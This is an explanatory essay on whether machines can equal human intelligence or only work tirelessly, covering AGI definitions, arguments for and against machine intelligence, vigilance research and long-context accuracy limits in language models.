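# Whether machines can match human intelligence in nearly every respect, or only be tireless and attentive

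## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science and engineering that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating, planning, diagnosing or proving theorems. Its researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about how far that work can go. Some expect machines to equal people in nearly every mental ability, while others expect them only to do well-defined mental work without tiring or losing attention. The dispute now concerns products on sale. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article by the science journalist George Musser, reports OpenAI's statement that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may have arrived, or become imminent, with its model Astra. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself.

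AGI is the usual name for a machine at human level, but researchers and companies define it in several incompatible ways, and by some older definitions it arrived years ago. Three plainer terms are useful here. A human-level machine does nearly every mental task, including learning new ones, at least as well as a competent adult. A tireless machine does specified mental work steadily, at any hour and in many copies, but does not match people in judgement, lasting learning or new ideas. An uneven machine is much better than people in some abilities and much worse in others.

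### One audit, three machines

An auditor checks, for shareholders and lenders, whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of the business. Much of the job is matching invoices to delivery notes and bank entries. Some of it is estimating figures that nobody can look up, such as how much of the money customers owe they will actually pay. The auditor also has to decide where to look, since a human team only has time to check a sample.

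A wholesaler might have two million invoices a year. A tireless machine would match them all, the last as carefully as the first, and could do it overnight if enough copies ran at once. It would list every mismatch using rules an accountant had written. The accountant would still work out which mismatches point to fraud and which to a careless clerk, judge the estimate of bad debts, and sign the audit opinion.

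A human-level machine would run the audit. It would plan the work, learn the wholesaler's unusual stock system in the first week, question the finance director about a warehouse whose contents never seem to move, and still have the answer a year later. A person might have to sign the audit, but only because the law required it.

The uneven machine is harder to picture, because no human auditor resembles it. It might read forty thousand contracts in an afternoon and trace a circle of payments through thirty shell companies that no human team would have found. The same machine might then accept a forged bank letter that a trainee would have questioned, or forget what the finance director explained the day before. A single score would mislead whoever used it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI systems on ten mental faculties and reporting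 a profile of strengths and weaknesses, which suits such a machine better.

A machine with human-level intelligence and one that is only tireless and attentive would both run on computers, so both could work through the night in many copies. Endurance therefore doesn't distinguish them. How steady present machines are is an empirical question, but the disagreement in principle is about whether machines can be more than tireless and attentive.

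### Four things that “intelligent” can mean

Caltech's *Will Machines Become More Intelligent Than Humans?*, an explainer for the public, gives a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. It then lists advantages that computers start with, including better memory, error-free arithmetic and continuous work without sleep. The list matches the definition poorly, because working without sleep lets a machine do more of what it can already do but doesn't increase the variety of environments in which it can achieve goals.

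The question involves four distinct things. Competence at a task is the quality of the result on one attempt, with ample time. Endurance is whether the thousandth attempt is as good as the first. Speed and the number of copies together determine how many attempts fit into a day. The ability to learn new tasks is whether a machine can become competent at something it could not do before, and stay competent. Within arithmetic, a pocket calculator has plenty of the first three, but it cannot learn new tasks. Musser distinguishes level of ability from generality by contrasting the calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general.

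Machines can do much more work without becoming more competent. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report largely from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If it kept falling fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the outcome "cognitive industrialization" and expect some degree of it even if the best models stop improving. They add that more advanced systems may need far more computation, which would use up part of the saving. Their projection is still a fair picture of a world full of tireless machines. In the audit, though, if a program cannot tell an honest estimate of bad debts from a dishonest one, its opinions will be unreliable even if ten thousand copies of it are running.

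A human-level machine depends most on the ability to learn. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and tests, counts learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for clarification as parts of generality. On this account, physical skill widens a system's range but is not required. Learning would also be worth more in a machine than in a person. Genewein and colleagues point out that engineers can copy a program together with its memory, so all the copies could in principle use what one learned in a week with the wholesaler's stock system, while every human trainee has to start afresh. This only works if the system retains what it learns, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5, a leading model of that year, a score of zero for storing new long-term memories.

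### Which humans?

Every definition of a human-level machine contains a comparison, and the choice of comparison can greatly change how capable the machine must be. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard, and expressly exclude the combined knowledge and skill of all such adults. The scale in *Defining AI Agents* has one level for systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and a higher level for those that reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, instead defines AGI as a system that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level.

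For the wholesaler these are very different machines. The median adult cannot audit a company, so a machine at that level would be useless for this task. One that equalled an ordinary working auditor would be worth using. A machine that equalled the best person in every field, including auditing, tax law and medical diagnosis, would have a broader range of expertise than anyone who has ever lived, even though it would not surpass the leading person in any single field.

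Comparing a machine with all people together sets a still higher standard. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term artificial superintelligence for a system that meets this standard. Such a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They fix the technology because people can do more with better tools. Without some such limit, the experts could meet any standard by building a superintelligence and using it.

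The "competent adult" in the definition of a human-level machine is best read as an adult competent at the task, which for an audit means an ordinary working auditor. This standard is stricter than the single educated adult used by Hendrycks and colleagues, since nobody is competent at every trade. It is much looser than requiring a machine to match the best expert in each field. Such choices explain part of the disagreement about when AGI will come, but not all of it. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

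Some writers would drop the comparison with humans. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) contains the objection that "human" names no fixed standard, because people differ by culture, schooling and access to tools, and that human competence itself reflects a narrow range of familiar tasks. On this view, "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot define a property of general problem-solving. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a related point using the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is the best that human adaptation has produced at chess but is clearly weaker than the best computers. It concludes that people specialize in surviving in the physical world and mistake their own range of abilities for generality.

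Both objections count against "human-level" as a mathematical concept. They matter less when we ask how machines will affect work and research, where the relevant comparison is sociological. The wholesaler choosing between a machine and an auditor needs to judge which does the audit better and what each costs, and can do that without a theory of general intelligence.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) separates two ideas that are commonly confused: human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, and human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results. A machine could have either without the other. The possibilities considered here concern results.

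### Lovelace, Turing and the Fitts list

Ada Lovelace described something close to the tireless machine in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In one of her examples, several astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients describing irregularities in the Moon's motion, and their results agreed exactly in sign and size for only 101. Lovelace thought calculation errors were the most common source of such discrepancies, and she expected the engine to eliminate those errors entirely. But she also wrote that the engine had “no pretensions whatever to originate anything” and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

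The mathematician Alan Turing took up her remark a century later. Turing (1950) granted that nothing Lovelace had seen suggested that a machine could have ideas of its own. But her engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could imitate any other digital computer, so if any such computer can originate something, hers could too. He answered the complaint that machines never do anything really new by saying that no one can be certain their own original work did not grow out of something they had been taught. He also rejected the complaint that machines never surprise us, saying that they often surprised him because he predicted their behaviour from hasty calculations. He thought people overlook this when they assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

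The answer about surprise is weaker than it looks. A tireless machine can surprise us by working out consequences that nobody had the patience to work out, and Lovelace could have accepted this without giving up her own claim.

Turing proposed to write a program resembling a child's mind and then to educate it, partly by signals of reward and punishment that would make the preceding actions more or less likely to recur. The teacher of such a machine would often be “very largely ignorant” of what went on inside it. Lovelace's limit assumes that people must know how to do a task before a machine can do it, and a machine that learned would remove that need. Turing also noticed that learned behaviour is never completely certain, so a learning machine gives up some of the reliability that made the engine attractive to astronomers. He hoped that machines would eventually compete with people “in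 all purely intellectual fields”, but he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments, and when he tried to train a machine himself, he taught it only a few things.

A year later the American psychologist Paul Fitts treated the matter as a practical problem in a report he edited on air traffic control, which advised which jobs to give to controllers and which to equipment. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the eleven entries that sum up the report's advice.

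| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing much information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
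| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The entry on routine work describes the tireless machine. Fitts and his colleagues explained that machines make fewer errors at repetitive tasks, respond more uniformly, and do not become bored or inattentive. The list has no entry on monitoring, but the discussion before it stresses that people are poor at sustained attention, or vigilance, which is the ability to keep noticing what matters over a long stretch of monotonous work. In tasks with long periods of inactivity, people lose interest and sometimes fall asleep. Fitts and his colleagues therefore recommended that machines monitor people, reversing the usual arrangement in which a person watches over an automatic system.

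They also warned that they could not foresee what engineers might build. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (de Winter and Hancock, 2015) reports a survey on the eleven statements, answered by 249 engineering students and 2,948 people in 103 countries. Respondents judged machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which the 1951 list had credited to humans. They still judged humans better at improvisation, induction and judgement. The survey recorded opinions and did not test the performance of people or machines. Other critics reject the division into two columns. According to de Winter and Dodou, some argue that people and computers have no fixed strengths, and that each new piece of automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses. Fitts himself later suspected that the human column reflected ignorance of how people perform these functions. If psychologists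 understood how a person performs a function, he wrote in 1962, engineers could presumably build a device that performs it as well or better.

### How present systems work

Most of the systems now in dispute build on a language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers tune these numbers until the program is good at predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text. It writes by predicting one fragment, adding that to the text and predicting again. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that the task is broader than it sounds, because good prediction requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

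An agent is a language model that uses tools, step by step, to reach a goal someone has given it. The model proposes a step, such as opening a ledger or running a search. Ordinary software carries out the step and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the cycle repeats until the work is finished or the budget runs out.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward, and descends from the scheme Turing sketched. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic test scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's numbers to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. This works best on checkable tasks, whose results a test can judge easily and reliably, such as balancing a ledger. Judgement tasks are those whose results only an experienced person can assess, or only time will show. Examples are deciding whether the wholesaler's estimate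 of bad debts is honest and choosing a direction for research.

Developers can also use more computation to answer a question after training. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers from which a test or a vote selects one. These methods can improve an answer considerably, but they don't change the numbers set in training, so the model starts the next question from the same point as the last.

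A proof checker is a program that verifies mathematical proofs. In Lean, the best-known example, a mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It rejects any proof with a gap and checks long proofs as strictly as short ones. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem holds as written. Someone must still check that the formal statement says what the mathematician meant, and the kernel can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving.

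### Why the answer matters

For economic growth, the two kinds of machine differ in which tasks they leave to people. A bottleneck task is one that machines cannot do and that limits total output however productive everything else becomes. Tireless machines could get through the wholesaler's invoices in a night, but the audit could not be finished until someone judged the bad debts. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks, with growing pressure to automate them. A human-level machine would remove nearly all the bottlenecks that are mental tasks.

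The stakes are larger in AI research because AI that improves AI could lead to an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway growth in which each gain makes the next come faster. Some of this research can be checked, such as making a program run in less time, but some requires judgement, such as deciding which of a hundred ideas deserves a month on an expensive computer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states the aim of building an automated AI researcher. If that researcher turns out to be a tireless machine, people will still have to choose among the ideas, and the pace of improvement will depend partly on those people.

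## Is there any reason why a machine could not match human intelligence?

No known law of physics or mathematical theorem rules out a machine with human-level intelligence, though several people believe they have found one. The argument that such a machine is possible starts from the human brain, which has human-level intelligence and appears to be an ordinary physical object. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) broke this argument into premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

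### The brain and how it arose

Chalmers first claims that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws and affect one another in lawful ways. Every other organ in the body seems to be one. He then claims that people will be able to emulate the brain, meaning simulate its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. An emulated brain would have human-level intelligence because it would behave like the original. So human-level AI will exist unless a disaster or a decision stops people from using their ability to build it. His standard is the average person, but the argument also applies to stricter standards, since an emulation of an experienced auditor could do audits.

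Chalmers argues that a computer could emulate a brain because computers can in principle simulate any physical process as closely as we like. A computer that tracked every molecule in a brain would therefore reproduce the brain's behaviour, even if nobody understood how thinking works. Emulation would be more practical if a coarser level of detail were enough, such as neurons and their connections. Engineers would then need a scan of a whole brain, a good model of each type of cell and a large enough computer. Nobody knows which level of detail would be both practical and sufficient.

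Opponents reject different steps of the argument. Dualists who think that a non-physical mind steers the brain deny that the brain is a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus deny that a computer could emulate it. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and Dreyfus thinks it doesn't work by applying rules to symbols. Chalmers answers that even if either is right, engineers could build machines that use the same processes as the brain. They have gone some way towards this in Dreyfus's case, because today's language models are networks of simple units that loosely resemble neurons, and nobody writes the rules of English into them.

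The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block allow that a computer might behave just like a person, but deny that it would therefore have a mind. This raises a serious question about consciousness and understanding, but it doesn't affect whether a machine could reach human level, which is defined here by what the machine can do. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects behaviour in a way that engineers could not copy, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

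In a separate argument, Chalmers reasons that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan, should be able to do the same, and much faster. An opponent can reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. The point about luck is a good one, because any creatures who ask this question will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, even if it failed on a billion others. Our existence therefore shows that ordinary matter can produce human-level intelligence, but it is very weak evidence of how hard that is to do.

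### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent formal system is rich enough for arithmetic, and a program could list its axioms, there are true statements it cannot prove. For any such system, he showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic, usually called G, that is true exactly when the system cannot prove it. If the system proved G, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, so G is true.

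The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, while a machine that works by the rules of the system can never prove it. The construction works for any machine, so Lucas concluded that no machine equals the human mind. Penrose developed the argument in 1994. *Are people smarter than machines?* (Maguire, Moser and Maguire, 2020) adds a related argument based on Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Maguire and colleagues suggest that people, unlike machines, can recognise this limit from outside.

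That last suggestion is weak. Recognising the limit means following a short proof, which a proof checker can also verify, and no one has shown that they can solve the problem itself.

Lucas's argument has a different fault. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if the system is consistent*, and the system can prove that conditional statement too. To do better than the system, a person has to know that it is consistent. Mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is, but Lucas's argument has to work for a system that captures everything a particular mathematician would accept, including mistakes. Such a system might consist of billions of numbers, and nobody could tell by looking that it was consistent. It probably wouldn't be, because mathematicians sometimes accept false proofs.

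As Maguire and colleagues report, Turing wrote in 1948 that a machine can make mistakes and still be intelligent, and Gödel's limit applies only to a reasoner that never contradicts itself. In 1950 he added that someone who outwits one machine has not outwitted them all, because there may be a cleverer one. He believed that mathematicians use a kind of intuition that no set of rules fully replaces, but in 1951 he said he could see no bounds on which human characteristics a machine might imitate.

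Even if Lucas were right, it would matter little for work. The machine in his argument would be unable to prove some peculiar sentences related to its own consistency, and jobs such as auditing don't require proving them.

### Can mathematics model a mind?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the thesis of their 2022 book that AGI is mathematically impossible. They are strict materialists, so they accept that the brain is physical. They argue that a computer runs algorithms, that an algorithm implements a mathematical model, and that science cannot build an adequate model of a complex system. They call a system complex if it exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and keeps changing the range of states it can be in, as people and societies do.

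The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's case concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the cases together. Many processes are not ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, money grows by 5% a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a typical player wins about as often as he loses, and a win and a loss together multiply his money by 0.9, so he loses about 5% a round. If every player starts with $100, after a hundred rounds the average holding is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 52 cents.

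Machine learning relies on averages over past cases. A low error rate in training carries over to new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life never supplies such a distribution, because both people and their surroundings are non-ergodic. If so, even excellent results in training don't guarantee good results on new cases.

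Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, but a machine can succeed without one. People also learn from a past that the future doesn't match, and they still cope. Landgrebe and Smith even define intelligence as the brain's capacity to respond suitably to non-ergodic events without preparation. If the brain is physical, as they also hold, then some physical mechanism has that capacity. Evolution produced that mechanism without a model of anything, and an engineer who trains a network writes down only a procedure for learning, not a model of the task. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that the trained network is itself a mathematical model, and an inadequate one. The dispute is then about whether a learned mechanism can cope well with a world that it describes badly. It is hard to believe that this is mathematically impossible, since people do it every day.

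Landgrebe and Smith also argue against the claim that a machine could match human intelligence by simulating the brain. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith point out that this is a conjecture, and that applying it to a brain would require the governing equations and exact starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, as well as the brain's surroundings. They add that even a perfect simulation would follow only one of the many courses the brain might take.

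The point about measurement is a strong objection to copying a particular brain particle by particle, but a much weaker one to Chalmers's premise, which only requires the emulation to reproduce patterns of behaviour approximately. A climate model can get the typical number of winter storms right without predicting the storm on a given Tuesday. Likewise, an emulated auditor would only have to audit as well as the original, not do exactly what the original would have done on a given day.

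In their discussion, Landgrebe and Smith accept that simulation may be possible in principle but say that the necessary models cannot be obtained in practice, which is a much weaker claim than mathematical impossibility. They spend much of the essay on flaws in published tests of AI, but concede that these flaws do not support their thesis. They also predict that machines will fail on sequences of words absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any long letter given to a language model is a new sequence, and models can handle such letters. If they mean new kinds of situations, the prediction is worth testing.

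### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, concede much more at the start. They grant that human thought is computation, so a program that behaves like a person must exist. Their claim is that nobody could find it by learning from examples in any realistic time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with perfect data and any learning method she likes, including methods that nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many examples as she wants, each pairing a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. Her task is to find a program *A*, below some maximum length, that does slightly better than guessing:

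Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours that are human-like in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Dr Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

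The proof is by contradiction and uses a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. The solver receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could give it the labelled strings, test the resulting program on fresh strings, repeat this several times and keep the best program. If that program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second would. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. van Rooij and colleagues conclude that learning human-like behaviour is intractable, meaning that the resources needed grow out of all proportion as situations become more complicated. They call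 present systems "decoys" and regard human-like AI within a few decades as astronomically unlikely.

The mathematics holds for the problem they formalised, but that problem has very little to do with people. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) explains why. For the proof to work, Dr Ingenia's method has to handle the labelled strings in Hirahara's puzzle, which could follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly. The proof therefore shows that learning *every* such pattern is intractable. Human behaviour is one highly structured pattern. A record of human chess games, for instance, contains almost only legal moves. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on Hirahara's strings.

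Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, and every step works as well as it did before. The conclusion would then be that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks have done so since 2012. The same steps would also "prove" that a machine cannot learn to separate dark pictures from bright ones.

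Results about the hardest cases are often less discouraging than they look. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a theorem, published by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest in 1992, about a neural network with only two hidden units and one output unit. Deciding whether any setting of the network's weights fits a given set of examples is NP-complete, so no known method solves the problem quickly in every case. Engineers can still train networks with billions of weights because their examples are not the worst possible ones and a good approximate fit is usually enough.

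*The Relativity of AGI* cites the "no free lunch" results, which show that all learning methods have the same expected error when averaged over every possible task with equal weight. A method that does better on some tasks must do worse on others, so neither a machine nor a person can be general in an absolute sense. People do well in the world they live in, which has a great deal of regular structure, and a machine only needs to do well in that same world to match them.

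van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair their proof by pointing to parts of human behaviour that really are unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms, after all, and some algorithms produce output that nobody can predict. Guerzhoy considers someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key and uses each key only once. No machine could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key. Neither could another person, so a machine that fails at this is no worse than we are. If the data included the person's working on paper, the learning problem might also become much easier.

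Whether a machine can feasibly learn human behaviour remains an open question. Guerzhoy has not shown that it can, and he doesn't claim to. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody who calls AGI inevitable has a proof that the search will succeed. That is a good reason to doubt confident forecasts, but it is much weaker than the impossibility result they announced.

### A long list of requirements

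*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 requirements for general intelligence and argues that none of them reduces to the others. One is symbol grounding, the requirement that a system's words connect to things in the world and not only to other words. Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, draws reasons for it from four disciplines. AI researchers ask whether a model's symbols refer to anything outside the model, and anthropologists observe that people build their concepts from bodily experience. In law, an agent whose words had no connection to the shared world could not be a witness. In economics, traders' beliefs must be about real goods.

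The claim that the requirements are irreducible comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of the sciences. Economists can talk about money, for example, even though coins, banknotes and bank balances share no physical property that a physicist could use to define it. Bakshi infers that progress on one requirement does not by itself bring progress on the others, so neither a single design advance nor an increase in size alone can produce AGI.

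Two properties may need different sciences to describe them and still arise from one process. A child who grows up in an ordinary family and goes to school acquires language, a sense of other people's motives and eventually the ability to keep a contract. Linguists, psychologists and lawyers describe these in vocabularies that don't reduce to one another, but nobody had to build each one into the child separately. Fodor's account gives some support to the view that a machine could match human intelligence, because it allows very different physical things to have the same higher-level property, and a computer might be one of them.

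Bakshi discusses only six of the listed requirements in full, and expects that some will turn out to reduce to others or to be met by designs already under development. Humans are also the only example of general intelligence available to study, so it is hard to separate what any intelligence needs from what people happen to have. The list works better as a warning about uneven progress, because if the requirements are even partly independent, engineers could satisfy many of them and still miss several others.

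### Would anyone want to build one?

The science fiction writer Charles Stross accepts that he cannot prove human-level AI impossible, but in a June 2011 essay he argues that people won't want it. Human intelligence grew out of the human body and lasted because it helped primates survive, and much of what helps a primate is useless to a buyer who wants work done. Buyers will want software that understands hints and takes on human tasks. They won't want it to sleep for about a third of the time, be lazy or moody, or have motives of its own, as a car would if it argued about the destination. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes his conclusion that we will see "increasingly solicitous machines" and no runaway growth in AI.

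The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Stross on Singularity* (Overcoming Bias) that most people who expect dramatic progress would agree with much of this. They too assume that designers will avoid human failings where they can. But how far AI systems differ from people is little help in predicting when they will appear, how fast they will improve or how much the economy will grow as a result.

Hanson's reply succeeds against most of Stross's list. Sleep, laziness and bad moods limit a worker's endurance, and a machine without them could still match people in judgement and learning. Motives are a harder case, because good work often involves pursuing questions that nobody set, as when an auditor wonders why the stock in one warehouse never moves. But that question follows from the goal of a fair audit, which a client can supply. The machine needs to work out what its goal requires, and it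 can do this without wanting anything for itself.

Stross also argues that switching off a conscious program might be murder, and that governments might restrict research that could lead to one. Chalmers likewise thinks that disinclination and deliberate prevention are the most likely obstacles to AI growing far beyond human ability. Stross's moral concern applies to a human-level machine only if the machine would be conscious, which we can't tell from its results alone.

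A related argument about money is now out of date. Naam wrote in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, which began as a post on Stross's blog, that very little work on human-like AI was under way because there was so little incentive to do it. OpenAI now plans to build an automated AI researcher.

The incentive to build a general system depends largely on whether it costs less than many special ones. Suppose a general system costs *G* to build and *g* to adapt to each task, while a special system costs *s* per task. The general system is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds *G*/(*s* − *g*). If, to invent some figures, *G* is $1 billion, *g* is $100,000 and *s* is $2.1 million, the threshold is 500 tasks. An economy contains many thousands of tasks. Most are too rare to justify spending $2.1 million on each, and no developer can build a special system for a task that nobody has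 foreseen.

The calculation leaves out running costs, which can favour special systems. A small program that only matches invoices, for example, is cheaper to run and easier to check at two million invoices a year than a general system. The saving also depends on how much of the general system's learning carries over between tasks. If every adaptation cost as much as starting from scratch, *g* would equal *s* and the general system would never pay for itself.

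A sensible buyer might therefore use special programs for common, well-defined work and a general system for everything else, so there would still be a strong reason to build the general system. Chalmers doubts that engineers can get very far with AI that only carries out specified tasks, because general intelligence may be the best route to high ability. He also doesn't expect restricting AI in this way to last, because sooner or later someone will build a system without the restriction.

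### From possible to built

The brain shows that some arrangement of matter has human-level intelligence, but not that a language model is close to being one, or how much work remains. Van Rooij and colleagues open their argument with Fodor's line, "Possible in principle bakes no bread." Chalmers wrote that AI would come "before long", by which he meant within centuries. In 2010 he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and he acknowledged that every approach so far had proved surprisingly difficult. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, although he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat more than half.

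The arguments that machines cannot match human intelligence fail. So if machines are still only tireless and attentive in 2050, it will be because the missing abilities were too hard or too expensive to build, or because people chose not to build them. Better methods can overcome difficulty and cheaper computing can reduce expense, so neither would show that the gap was permanent.

It may also be hard to tell when a machine has matched human intelligence. Maguire and colleagues prove that no finite number of questions can establish what a hidden program does in every case, because another program could always give the same answers to those questions and a different answer to one that was not asked. They conclude that it is more useful to ask which human abilities are hard for machines to imitate, and for how long, than whether a machine has fully equalled a person. The proof applies equally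 to people. A firm that interviews an auditor for an hour cannot be certain how she will handle the next set of accounts, but it has good grounds for hiring her if the questions were varied and she could not have prepared the answers.

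## Are machines in fact tireless and attentive?

### The clock test

The Royal Air Force discovered during the Second World War how poor people are at sustained attention. Its radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for the small blips that revealed German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more and more blips as a watch went on, according to *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies, and submarines got past them. The air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He wanted to find the best length for a shift, as Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*.

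Mackworth built a blank clock face with a six-inch pointer that jumped forward once a second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and the person watching had to press a key. A watch lasted two hours, and each half hour contained about 1,800 jumps, of which 12 were double. In the results he published in 1948, watchers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, and 28% in the last. Anyone could see a double jump when looking for it, so lack of skill doesn't explain the misses.

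The loss was easy to reverse. Watchers who rested every other half hour kept performing about as well as they had at the start, and a telephone call asking them to do better restored their performance for a while. Telling them at once whether they had caught or missed a signal also helped.

Psychologists still disagree about why attention lapses. One explanation is that the work is so dull that the mind wanders. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued nearly the opposite in their 2008 review, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*. People rate vigilance tasks as demanding, and blood flow in the brain falls along with performance, which suggests that watching uses up some limited mental resource. Part of the decline may also occur because watchers start to require more evidence before responding. Signal detection theory distinguishes between this threshold and the ability to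 tell a signal from the background. People who see few signals come to expect few, so they raise their threshold. They then raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer real signals.

### Fresh copies and long runs

A language model doesn't tire from one job to the next as a person does. Its weights don't change while it works, so if a firm gives each of two million invoices to a fresh copy, the last copy is identical to the first. The results may vary by chance, but they won't get worse as the work goes on.

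Agents have difficulty when a single run is long, because the text they work from grows with every step, and models become less accurate as it gets longer.

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. The models did best when that document came first or last. When it was in the middle of twenty or more, GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse than with no documents. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) made the search harder by using questions that shared almost no words with the answer. A text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask which character had been to Dresden. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, answered 99% of these questions correctly when the text was short, but only 70% when it ran to about 24,000 words. Newer models can take in far longer texts, so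 these figures don't show where a current model would start to fail. But auditors often have to make the kind of connection *NoLiMa* tested, when two documents describe the same transaction in different words.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) isolated a second weakness in long runs: models became less accurate as the turns accumulated. Each model received a list of words with a number attached to each. At every turn, it was given some of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and even small models did the first step almost perfectly.

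Longer text was part of the reason. To look for another, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The model made new mistakes more often when the record contained more of them. This makes sense for a program trained to continue text, since the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes. Making the models larger did not remove the effect, but letting them write out their reasoning before each answer largely removed it. GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one turn.

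A model can develop something like fatigue, caused by the text it has accumulated rather than by how long it has been running. An engineer can relieve it by deleting the old text and restarting the model from a summary, which removes most of the clutter and many of the old mistakes. But the summary may also omit useful details, such as what the finance director said on Tuesday about the warehouse.

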